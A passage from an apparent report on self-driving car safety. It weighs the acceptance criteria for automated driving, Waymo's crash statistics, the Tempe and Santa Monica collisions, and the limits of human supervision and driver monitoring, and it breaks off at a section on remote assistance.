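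Neither law sets a minimum level of resistance that a manufacturer must demonstrate, such as a limit on the share of attacks that may succeed. UN Regulation No. 155 comes closer, because each approval authority must tell the others what minimum performance levels it has adopted. Those levels can differ between countries, though the regulation has a procedure for settling disagreements. Under Article 15, providers must declare accuracy figures and the European Commission is to encourage benchmarks, but the article does not define the "appropriate" level of robustness.

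There is a reasonable case for not setting a numerical standard. A fixed test would soon be out of date, and developers could tune their systems to it, as with China's standardised scenarios. A limit on changes to individual pixels would also have little relevance to a stolen sign. Regulators could instead require testers who know the defences to attack the complete vehicle for a set time, and then publish how often its driving changed dangerously.

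Breier and Hou propose that manufacturers get no credit for resistance to hardware attacks until they have the required evidence. Regulators could extend this useful rule to sensor attacks. The sticker attack on the taxi would then keep the high feasibility rating of a copied design until tests supported a lower one.

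## How safe is safe enough, and what crash data show

On the city streets where they operate, Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human-driven cars. This is good evidence that they do less harm than the average driver. It does not settle whether they are safe enough, because engineers and regulators judge that by three criteria, only one of which is a comparison with the average driver. Deaths are so rare that even the largest fleet has barely driven enough miles to support any conclusion about them.

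### Three acceptance criteria

Positive risk balance requires automated driving to cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. Because this criterion compares total harm, it permits new kinds of crashes as long as automated vehicles prevent more harm than they add.

A fleet with low total risk can still fail the ISO 26262 criterion, absence of unreasonable risk, if part of the remaining risk is unacceptable, such as the risk from a known fault that the company could have fixed cheaply. Waymo makes this criterion the main goal of its safety case. The company says that its crash statistics are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable, and that it decides this before releasing each software version.

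The third criterion, used in British law and the UN rules, is that the vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is a higher standard than average human driving, which includes driving by people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

| Criterion | Yardstick | Evidence that bears on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Total harm from the human driving replaced | Crash rates per mile | One group may lose while the total improves |
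| Absence of unreasonable risk | What society accepts | Hazard analysis, tests, the safety case | Somebody has to decide what is unreasonable |
| Competent and careful driver | What a good driver would have done | Reconstruction of particular events | Nobody has a crash rate for careful drivers |

Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects to using the average driver as the benchmark, calling "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. The other two criteria partly address that objection, but they are harder to test with numbers.

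### Passing on average and failing a group

Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers seriously injure 60 car occupants and 10 cyclists, while a driverless fleet seriously injures 20 occupants and 20 cyclists.

| | Human drivers | Driverless fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 60 | 20 | −67% |
| Cyclists | 10 | 20 | +100% |
| Total | 70 | 40 | −43% |

The fleet has a positive risk balance, but it has also doubled the danger to cyclists, who get none of the benefit of riding in the car. Many people would call that unreasonable, and if a careful driver would have avoided hitting the extra cyclists, the fleet fails the third criterion too. Similarly, a fleet that is excellent on main roads but poor outside schools will look good overall, because cars spend little time outside schools.

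Waymo's own figures do not show this pattern for the groups they cover. The company reports 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than average drivers would have had, 86 per cent fewer with cyclists and 82 per cent fewer with motorcyclists. But the figures do not separate children from adults or school zones from other streets, and they omit dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that Waymo's recall filing on school buses reported no collisions, so the injury statistics include none of the school-bus violations.

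### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 am, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street, where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and ran across the street, emerging from behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right front headlight. She had come from the car's left, so she had almost cleared its path. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

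Waymo said the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. In the statement Blad quotes, the company added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

The claim is plausible because it only requires the software to brake about 0.3 seconds sooner than a person, which software can easily do. If the car braked at 7 m/s², it needed 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph. A driver who slowed only to 14 mph would have braked for 1.3 metres, and so would have started braking 2.3 metres later. A car at 17 mph covers that distance in 0.3 seconds.

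But "in this same situation" implies that the model's driver was also travelling at 17 mph. A careful driver might have been going slower before the girl appeared. With the same reaction time and braking, a driver approaching at 10 mph would have stopped before reaching her, because they would have travelled much less far while reacting and needed only 1.4 metres to brake to a stop.

There were reasons to go slowly. It was drop-off time, and NHTSA (2026) recorded other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars nearby. A driver who knows school runs expects a child to come out between stopped cars. Waymo's comparison measures how quickly the car reacted but not whether it anticipated the danger, and anticipation is a large part of what "careful" means.

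Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph one. The car could have obeyed both limits. Subtracting 3.6 metres for braking leaves over 8 metres to speed up from 15 to 17 mph, which requires a gentle acceleration of about 0.7 m/s². The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the slower zone, so the allegation is possible but unproven. Even if the car stayed within both limits, a careful driver might not have sped up at that point.

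Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor, defended the car in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He said that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have done more damage. This is a fair point about average drivers, and so about positive risk balance, but it doesn't show that the car matches a careful driver, who would also keep to the limit near a school.

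The car probably reacted better than a person would have, but Waymo has not shown that the car approached the queue as a careful driver would. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause and does not appear to have published a final report. NHTSA's investigation covers the car's intended behaviour in school zones, so it may show more directly whether the approach was careful enough.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

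Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, explained in 2016 why test driving says so little about deaths. If deaths occur at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *m* miles is:

*P*(no deaths) = e^(−*rm*)

To be 95 per cent confident that a fleet is less deadly than human driving, the clean record must be one that a fleet at the human rate would achieve no more than 5 per cent of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives:

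*m* = ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

Kalra and Paddock used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes *m* about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a higher human rate of 1.34 for 2022, which lowers *m* to about 224 million miles.

The calculation assumes that nobody dies. Each death raises the distance the fleet must drive before anyone can draw the same conclusion:

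| Deaths observed | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Measuring the death rate takes many more miles of driving than showing that it is below some limit. The typical relative error of a count of *n* deaths is 1/√*n*, so estimating the rate to within 20 per cent at 95 per cent confidence requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

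### The three fatal crashes

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts the total six months earlier at 170.7 million. At that pace, Waymo passed 275 million in early July. It is the only company known to have done so among those that file crash reports with NHTSA, because it is the only one of them that publishes its mileage.

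The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymos and reports that the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. A passenger in another car died. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that it was the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian, and another vehicle then hit him and drove off, according to Boing Boing (2025).

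The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. According to details from Waymo and the police reported in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026), a man stepped into the road, and an SUV going at 35 mph in a 30 mph zone threw him about 9 metres into the Waymo's lane. The Waymo detected him from 46 metres away and had slowed from 24 to 5 mph when he struck its left rear side.

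Two of these deaths occurred within the 271.3 million miles, a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.1 to 2.7. The human rate of 1.1 to 1.4 lies well inside that interval, so the record is compatible with Waymo being anywhere from ten times safer than human drivers to twice as dangerous. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because national statistics count each death once, whereas this tally counts against Waymo any fatal crash involving one of its cars.

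One could instead count only deaths that a Waymo vehicle caused, and there appear to be none. But then the human figure must also exclude deaths that the driver did not cause. If drivers caused three-quarters of the deaths in that figure, the human rate would fall to 0.82 per 100 million miles, and the fleet would need to drive about 366 million miles without causing a death.

Waymo says it has driven too few miles to show a statistically significant reduction in deaths, and it reports deaths together with serious injuries.

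### What Waymo's injury data show

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the data on them are stronger. Waymo compares the crash reports it must file with NHTSA against police records of crashes by human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from average drivers over the same distance | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
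|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated as if the figures for human drivers were exact and the crashes were independent, so they cover only chance variation.

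The improvement varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 per cent, but front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, where average drivers would have had 13, but the difference is too small to rule out chance.

Earlier peer-reviewed papers, mostly by Waymo researchers, had similar findings. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found that Waymo had 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-recorded crashes than the human benchmark. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found that, of eleven crash types, intersection crashes fell the most.

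Insurance claims are a different measure because they count requests for payment, whether or not the police wrote a report. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles than the overall driving population. Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, the figures were 86 and 90 per cent, so better vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage.

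The best outside check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. The institute counted only the crashes in reports from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction is probably between about 59 and 75 per cent. The injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, very close to Waymo's own result.

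The two sources differ on San Francisco. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes there, at 90 per cent, compared with 65 per cent in Los Angeles. IIHS found a 35 per cent reduction in all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, compared with 71 per cent in Los Angeles. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be responsible. If San Francisco's police record few minor crashes, human drivers there look safer than they are. Waymo's estimate may instead overstate the reduction, because it depends on an injury benchmark for San Francisco that is 2.7 times the one for Los Angeles. Even if that benchmark were double the true rate, the reduction would still be 80 per cent.

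In a small sample from Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's later and larger dataset for the city shows 84 per cent fewer injury crashes.

### Tesla and the other fleets

Nobody outside the companies can calculate a comparable crash rate for the other American robotaxis, because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Among the crashes from 2021 to 2024 that IIHS judged serious enough for a police report, 50 involved Cruise vehicles and 10 involved Zoox vehicles. Those counts could reflect good or bad driving, depending on how far the vehicles drove.

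Because mileage data are missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead, which it can do for every company that files reports. This method can show that one type makes up an unusually large share of a fleet's crashes, but a fleet with the same mix as human drivers could still crash ten times as often.

Tesla's figures are especially easy to misread. Most crash reports for Level 2 systems concern Teslas, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes more to the number of Teslas on the road than to a higher risk per mile. The crash rate of a supervised Tesla also reflects both the software and the driver, who may have prevented crashes that the software would have caused. It is therefore weak evidence of how safe the same software would be without a driver.

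Even if Tesla published its driverless mileage, its robotaxis would need their own benchmark because they don't drive late at night, when human crash rates are generally higher. In early October, Tesla moved their closing time in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m., and Elon Musk said the obstacle to driving later was avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark.

Crash counts that ignore mileage can also make a fleet look less safe than it is. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but the fleet was growing quickly. Of this year's 186 crashes, more than 80 per cent caused no apparent injury, and the Waymo was standing still in 82.

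### Objections to the comparison

Critics ask whether Waymo drives on easier roads than people do. The company bases its human benchmark on crashes in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because it has no hourly figures for human mileage, and the data include almost no driving in snow. These gaps matter, but the human benchmark for injury crashes would have to be 5.6 times too high to erase Waymo's advantage, and no plausible difference between streets in the same city is that large. The data also don't measure Waymo's performance on freeways, where its cars have repeatedly entered construction zones.

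Under-reporting affects the result more. About a third of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The correction is reasonable, but it uses national estimates, and reporting habits vary between cities. Waymo's own reports, by contrast, include many trivial bumps. In 41 per cent of its collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

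Waymo's most quoted number is more sensitive to the correction for under-reporting. In September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury. It estimated this figure by subtracting its own 183 injury crashes from the 1,024 expected of human drivers and assuming one injured person per crash. Without the correction, the difference would be about 510.

Waymo also has an interest in the outcome of its research. It replies that it publishes the data for others to check and that journals have reviewed its methods. The IIHS study addresses this concern better, though it too relies on mileage that Waymo supplied. The case of Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, shows why outside checks matter. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi and was dragged 20 feet to the kerb. According to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous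 Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), California regulators concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about what happened.

Software changes are a harder problem because the 271.3 million miles combine many versions, and a new version can introduce a new fault, as the school-bus release did. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At the human death rate, that much driving would produce 0.18 deaths on average, so a version that lasts a month could be several times more dangerous than a human driver without anyone detecting it from the number of deaths. Waymo replies that dividing the data by version would make the statistics too weak and that it tests each version against its acceptance criteria before release. That is sensible, but it means confidence in today's software depends on the safety case, while the crash record is evidence that the process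 has worked so far.

Rare, severe events could also quickly change how Waymo compares with human drivers. Human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance that Waymo has driven, so a single shared fault that killed three people in one afternoon would match that total. Waymo has simulated its software in reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it took the place of the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it took the place of the other driver. These simulations are useful for known kinds of crash, but they cannot include a failure that human drivers never have.

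A lower crash rate may not reduce harm if the service adds traffic. Streetsblog USA cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15 per cent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars. Waymo says total traffic would have to grow by over 80 per cent to cancel out the benefit, but this is the wrong calculation. At 18 per cent of the human injury-crash rate, the fleet increases injury crashes overall if it drives more than about 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile it replaces. That is unlikely when riders would otherwise have taken a taxi. But a trip that replaces a train ride replaces no car miles, so it adds risk even if the car drives well.

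### What the data say about deliberate attacks

Crash data are almost no help in predicting how a fleet would cope with deliberate attacks. The rate of crashes caused by attackers is the number of attempts per mile multiplied by the share that succeed, and crash data can only limit that product. If nobody has tried to blind a Waymo's lidar or hide a stop sign from it, the crash record over 271.3 million miles would be the same whether such attempts always fail or always succeed.

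## The driver as supervisor

Waymo's crash record comes from cars with no human driver, but most cars that can steer themselves still have one, and their makers rely on that person to catch the software's errors. An attentive driver can catch many of them, but people find it hard to stay attentive to a machine that rarely fails. Some errors also leave even an attentive driver too little time to react.

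### Continuous supervision and takeover on request

A driver who supervises driver assistance cannot rely on a warning, because software that misreads a scene may detect nothing unusual. The driver therefore has to watch the road for hours while almost nothing goes wrong. A fallback user in a Level 3 car does get a takeover request, but then has to go quickly from not watching the road at all to understanding what is happening and driving.

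At 130 km/h a car covers about 36 metres a second, so it travels about 360 metres during a 10-second takeover request. The system can give that much notice of a limit on its map, such as the end of a motorway. But if its sensors first recognise fallen cargo on the road from 200 metres away, the car will reach it in 5.5 seconds. A Level 3 car therefore has to brake for sudden obstacles or steer around them by itself.

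### Why supervisors miss errors

People get worse at spotting rare events during a long watch, even if nothing distracts them. Psychologists call this vigilance loss. Overtrust means relying on a system more than its performance justifies. For example, a driver whose car has stopped by itself at 500 red lights may not check whether it is slowing for the next one.

In mode confusion, the driver is wrong about what the system is doing. For example, she may turn the wheel hard enough to switch off the automatic steering while the speed control stays on, and assume the car is still holding its lane. A driver can also lose situation awareness, the up-to-date knowledge of what is around the car. If she looks up from a phone and sees brake lights, she may not know whether a motorcycle is beside her.

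The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report on a fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, attributes the operator's distraction to automation complacency, a drop in performance that occurs when a person does not monitor an automated system closely enough. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial plants. They have also found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail.

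This limits how much a better system improves safety. If the system makes a dangerous error every *d* miles and the driver catches a share *c* of them, one error gets through every *d*/(1 − *c*) miles. The figures below are illustrative:

| System errs dangerously every | Driver catches | One error gets through every |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 99% | 1,000,000 miles |
| 100,000 miles | 99% | 10,000,000 miles |
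| 100,000 miles | 90% | 1,000,000 miles |
| 100,000 miles | 80% | 500,000 miles |

A system that errs a tenth as often is no safer in use if the driver's catch rate falls from 99 to 90 per cent. Such a fall is plausible because somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet a dangerous error about every ten months with the worse system, but only about every eight years with the better one. By then, the driver would have had little practice at intervening and little reason to expect an emergency. A developer therefore cannot measure how well drivers supervise an early version and assume that they will supervise a later one equally well.

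### How long a takeover takes

In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and three co-authors pooled 129 studies of takeovers from automated driving. The average takeover time was a little under three seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They were quicker in urgent situations, when the takeover request included sound or vibration, and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, though owners of reliable cars rarely get such practice.

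In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car when there is no emergency. Their 26 participants used the car at 70 mph on a simulated motorway, sometimes while reading a magazine. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and the median rose from about 4.6 seconds without the magazine to about 6.1 with it. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than 900 metres in 25.7 seconds. The slowest participant might have reacted faster with a deadline, but the range is wide enough that a safe design cannot rely on the average takeover time.

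Drivers also find it easier to resume control than to drive well afterwards. Christian Gold and colleagues in Munich found in 2013 that drivers given five seconds' notice to take over acted sooner than drivers given seven, but generally made worse decisions. In a 2014 simulator study led by Natasha Merat at the University of Leeds, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off.

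Simulator results may not carry over to real roads. Participants know that something will probably happen, which should make them react faster than an owner on a familiar commute. But they may hurry less because they are in no danger.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a modified Volvo SUV. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes while one employee supervised from the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data and cameras:

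| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the system labels her a vehicle | Looking down since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 | Labels her an unknown object and predicts that she will not move | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
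| 1.5 | Labels her an unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle, fully in the car's path; begins a one-second pause in braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Ends the pause, sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes over | Begins to steer; brakes only after the impact |

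The system detected the woman early enough but failed to predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in the next lane would stay in it. As a result, she walked steadily for several seconds without the system predicting that she would cross. Uber had not programmed the system to account for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, although it trained its operators to expect them.

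When the system finally recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 43 mph. Avoiding her would have required braking harder than the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

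Braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the emergency, instead of pausing first, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph, if the brakes had reached full force at once. The system also did not alert the operator when the pause began, even though Uber was relying on her to act during it.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put it, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and concluded that such an operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

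Uber had removed several other protections. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched both off during automated driving because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

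About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras faced the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber had no safety division and no company-wide safety plan. After the crash, it put the second operator back and added a system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and phased out the braking pause.

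### Who gets the blame

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the fatal 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe, Arizona. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

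*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may wrongly assign responsibility to somebody who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a passage that the columnist John Naughton quotes on his blog, Memex, Elish argues that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, while the person closest to it takes the blame. Naughton counts the Uber operator as an example.

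The term fits her only in part. She had substantial control over the outcome, with a steering wheel, a brake pedal and enough time to use them, and she was breaking company policy by using her phone. But she had no say in the braking pause, the disabled Volvo systems or the loss of a second operator. Uber also relied on hours of unbroken attention as its last protection, although the NTSB says research consistently shows that people are very poor at monitoring automation. Blaming her alone would leave a company free to repeat that design with another operator.

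### Sixteen crashes with an operator on board

Operators at Avride, which runs robotaxis on Uber's app in Dallas, may have had much less chance to intervene. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the company on 6 May 2026. The opening notice, *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), cites 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one with an alleged minor injury. Avride's cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead and hit stationary objects. An operator was supervising from the driver's seat in all 16 crashes.

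In *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*, Jones (2026) writes that only one of the crash reports mentions an operator trying to intervene. Avride replied that the operators were trained, that most of the cars were moving slowly and that other road users had set off many of the events (Carrier Management, 2026).

In August Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride refers to 21 incidents but does not explain why this number is higher than NHTSA's 16. Avride wrote that sudden sideways manoeuvres could leave the operator with "inadequate time to intervene effectively". This is plausible, because a car moving sideways at one metre a second closes a one-metre gap in a second, about as long as a driver needs to react.

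Avride also wrote that the software could carry out a wrong manoeuvre with high confidence, so a warning that depends on the software's own uncertainty would not have helped. The company says updates completed in April fixed the fault. A further update, which it was still installing in August, warns the operator of a possible collision during a sideways manoeuvre. The warning will help only if it comes early enough for the operator to act. Blaming an operator for such a crash if she had no time to act would be a clearer case of a moral crumple zone than Tempe.

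### Tesla and the red lights

In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision. The agency had 58 reports of cars running red lights, driving the wrong way or breaking other traffic laws, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the reports, a Tesla entered a junction on red and collided with another vehicle, and four of those collisions injured people. By December 2025, NHTSA had counted about 80 alleged violations. It does not appear to have published a finding or obtained a recall from the evaluation.

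A supervisor may have little time to intervene, for example when the car approaches a red light. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes comfortably, at 3 m/s², must start braking about 32 metres before the line. With emergency braking, at 7 m/s², it can start as late as about 14 metres before it. The car travels between those two points in 1.3 seconds. Until the first point, the driver has no sign that anything is wrong. If she then needs a second to move her foot and press the pedal, she has 0.3 seconds to decide that the car is not going to stop. She can give herself more time by braking earlier, but then she overrules the system at lights where it would usually have stopped.

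NHTSA is also investigating how Full Self-Driving performs in sun glare, fog and dust. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the agency has upgraded the inquiry, which covers about 3.2 million cars, to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall. In the nine crashes under review, one of which killed a pedestrian, the system did not detect that its cameras were impaired until just before impact. Tesla's later update would have affected only three of these crashes. Glare and fog can also blind the driver, who may therefore be least able to help when supervision is most necessary.

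Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, have since reported three more fatal crashes in which federal records list a Tesla system as engaged. The records are partly redacted, and listing a system as engaged does not establish that it caused the crash or show what the driver was doing.

### The interventions nobody counts

Defenders of supervised driving can fairly reply that these crash counts include only the failures of supervision, because when a driver catches an error there is usually no crash to report. Avride's 16 crashes could have come from 1,600 dangerous errors if its operators caught 99 per cent of them, or from 32 if they caught half. The crash count alone therefore doesn't show how often the software makes dangerous errors or how well the operators supervise it.

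Federal data on a larger number of crashes have the same gap. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, analysed 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an ADS had been engaged within the previous 30 seconds. Her yearly percentages for light vehicles imply that the ADS was still engaged at impact in about 270 crashes with a safety driver on board, and that the safety driver had deliberately switched it off before impact in roughly 90 others. The safety driver had therefore intervened in about a quarter of these crashes.

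The share was much higher in the nine sideswipes where an automated car with a safety driver on board hit a vehicle travelling in the same direction. In eight of them, the safety driver had already taken over. Some of these drivers may have acted too late, and others may have steered into the other vehicle while avoiding something else. The remaining crashes are not necessarily failures of supervision either, because the automated car was often standing still when another vehicle hit it. Espeland presents the data as descriptive statistics and makes no safety claims.

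Companies have better evidence than the public. Avride's review before the recall also used records of near misses and ADS disengagements. A developer can replay each takeover in simulation and estimate whether a crash would have followed. If companies published the number of dangerous errors, the share that drivers caught and the miles driven, outsiders could calculate the value of supervision directly.

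### What driver monitoring has to detect

Cars monitor drivers mainly through sensors in the steering wheel, which detect the driver's hands or the small forces they apply, and a camera that tracks her head and eyes. Neither method can measure whether she understands what is happening on the road.

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance in countries that apply it. The manufacturer must design the system to guard against overreliance and mode confusion. The car must also check that the driver remains engaged and warn her if she looks away for about five seconds. If she ignores increasingly strong warnings, the car must eventually stop on its own. Later amendments allowed hands-free driving on motorways, which makes the camera that monitors the driver more important.

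At 130 km/h, a car covers 180 metres in the five seconds before the first warning. The Tempe operator's last look at her phone lasted about five seconds, so a warning after that delay would have come about a second before the impact, when she looked up anyway. However, the system would have warned her during a 26.5-second look earlier in the trip, and repeated warnings might have persuaded her to put the phone away.

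UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, and since 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h. The fallback user may look away from the road, so the car checks only whether she is available. She must be in the seat with her belt fastened, and the car must have detected at least two signs of availability within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of a control. Otherwise it warns her, and if she still does not respond, it requests a takeover within 15 seconds.

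After a takeover request, the car normally has to keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself. If it then brakes at 4 m/s² from 130 km/h, it travels more than 500 metres between the request and coming to a stop. The regulation also requires the car to handle an imminent collision without waiting for the driver. This is a sounder division of work than Uber's in Tempe, because the person only has to take over when there is time.

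Monitoring drivers can keep their eyes on the road without making them ready to act. Trent Victor and colleagues tested this on a track in 2018 with 106 drivers, who supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then swerved, revealing a stationary car or a large bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers in the relevant tests crashed while looking at the obstacle. Many people apparently expect a car that has driven well for half an hour to handle any hazard that follows.

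Drivers also learn how much attention the monitoring requires. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. As they gained experience, they let fewer warnings escalate by responding just in time, but they did not give up other activities.

Driver monitoring is still useful, because a driver who never looks at the road cannot catch an error that she has to see. Most of the drivers in Victor's experiment also avoided the obstacle. But a manufacturer cannot assume that a driver who is watching the road will brake. The United States has no federal counterpart to Regulation No. 171. After investigating crashes involving Ford's partial automation, NTSB (2026) listed the limitations of driver monitoring and the lack of federal guidelines for such systems among the safety issues.

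## Remote human assistance

A robotaxi has no driver to supervise it, but its operator employs remote staff who can answer its requests for guidance. They usually see nothing of a trip until a request arrives. Their help works well when the car is stopped and its software cannot determine how to proceed, but it cannot prevent an imminent collision. A wrong answer can also override a correct decision by the software, as in Austin on 12 January 2026, when one sent a stopped robotaxi past a school bus that was loading children.

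### How a car asks for help

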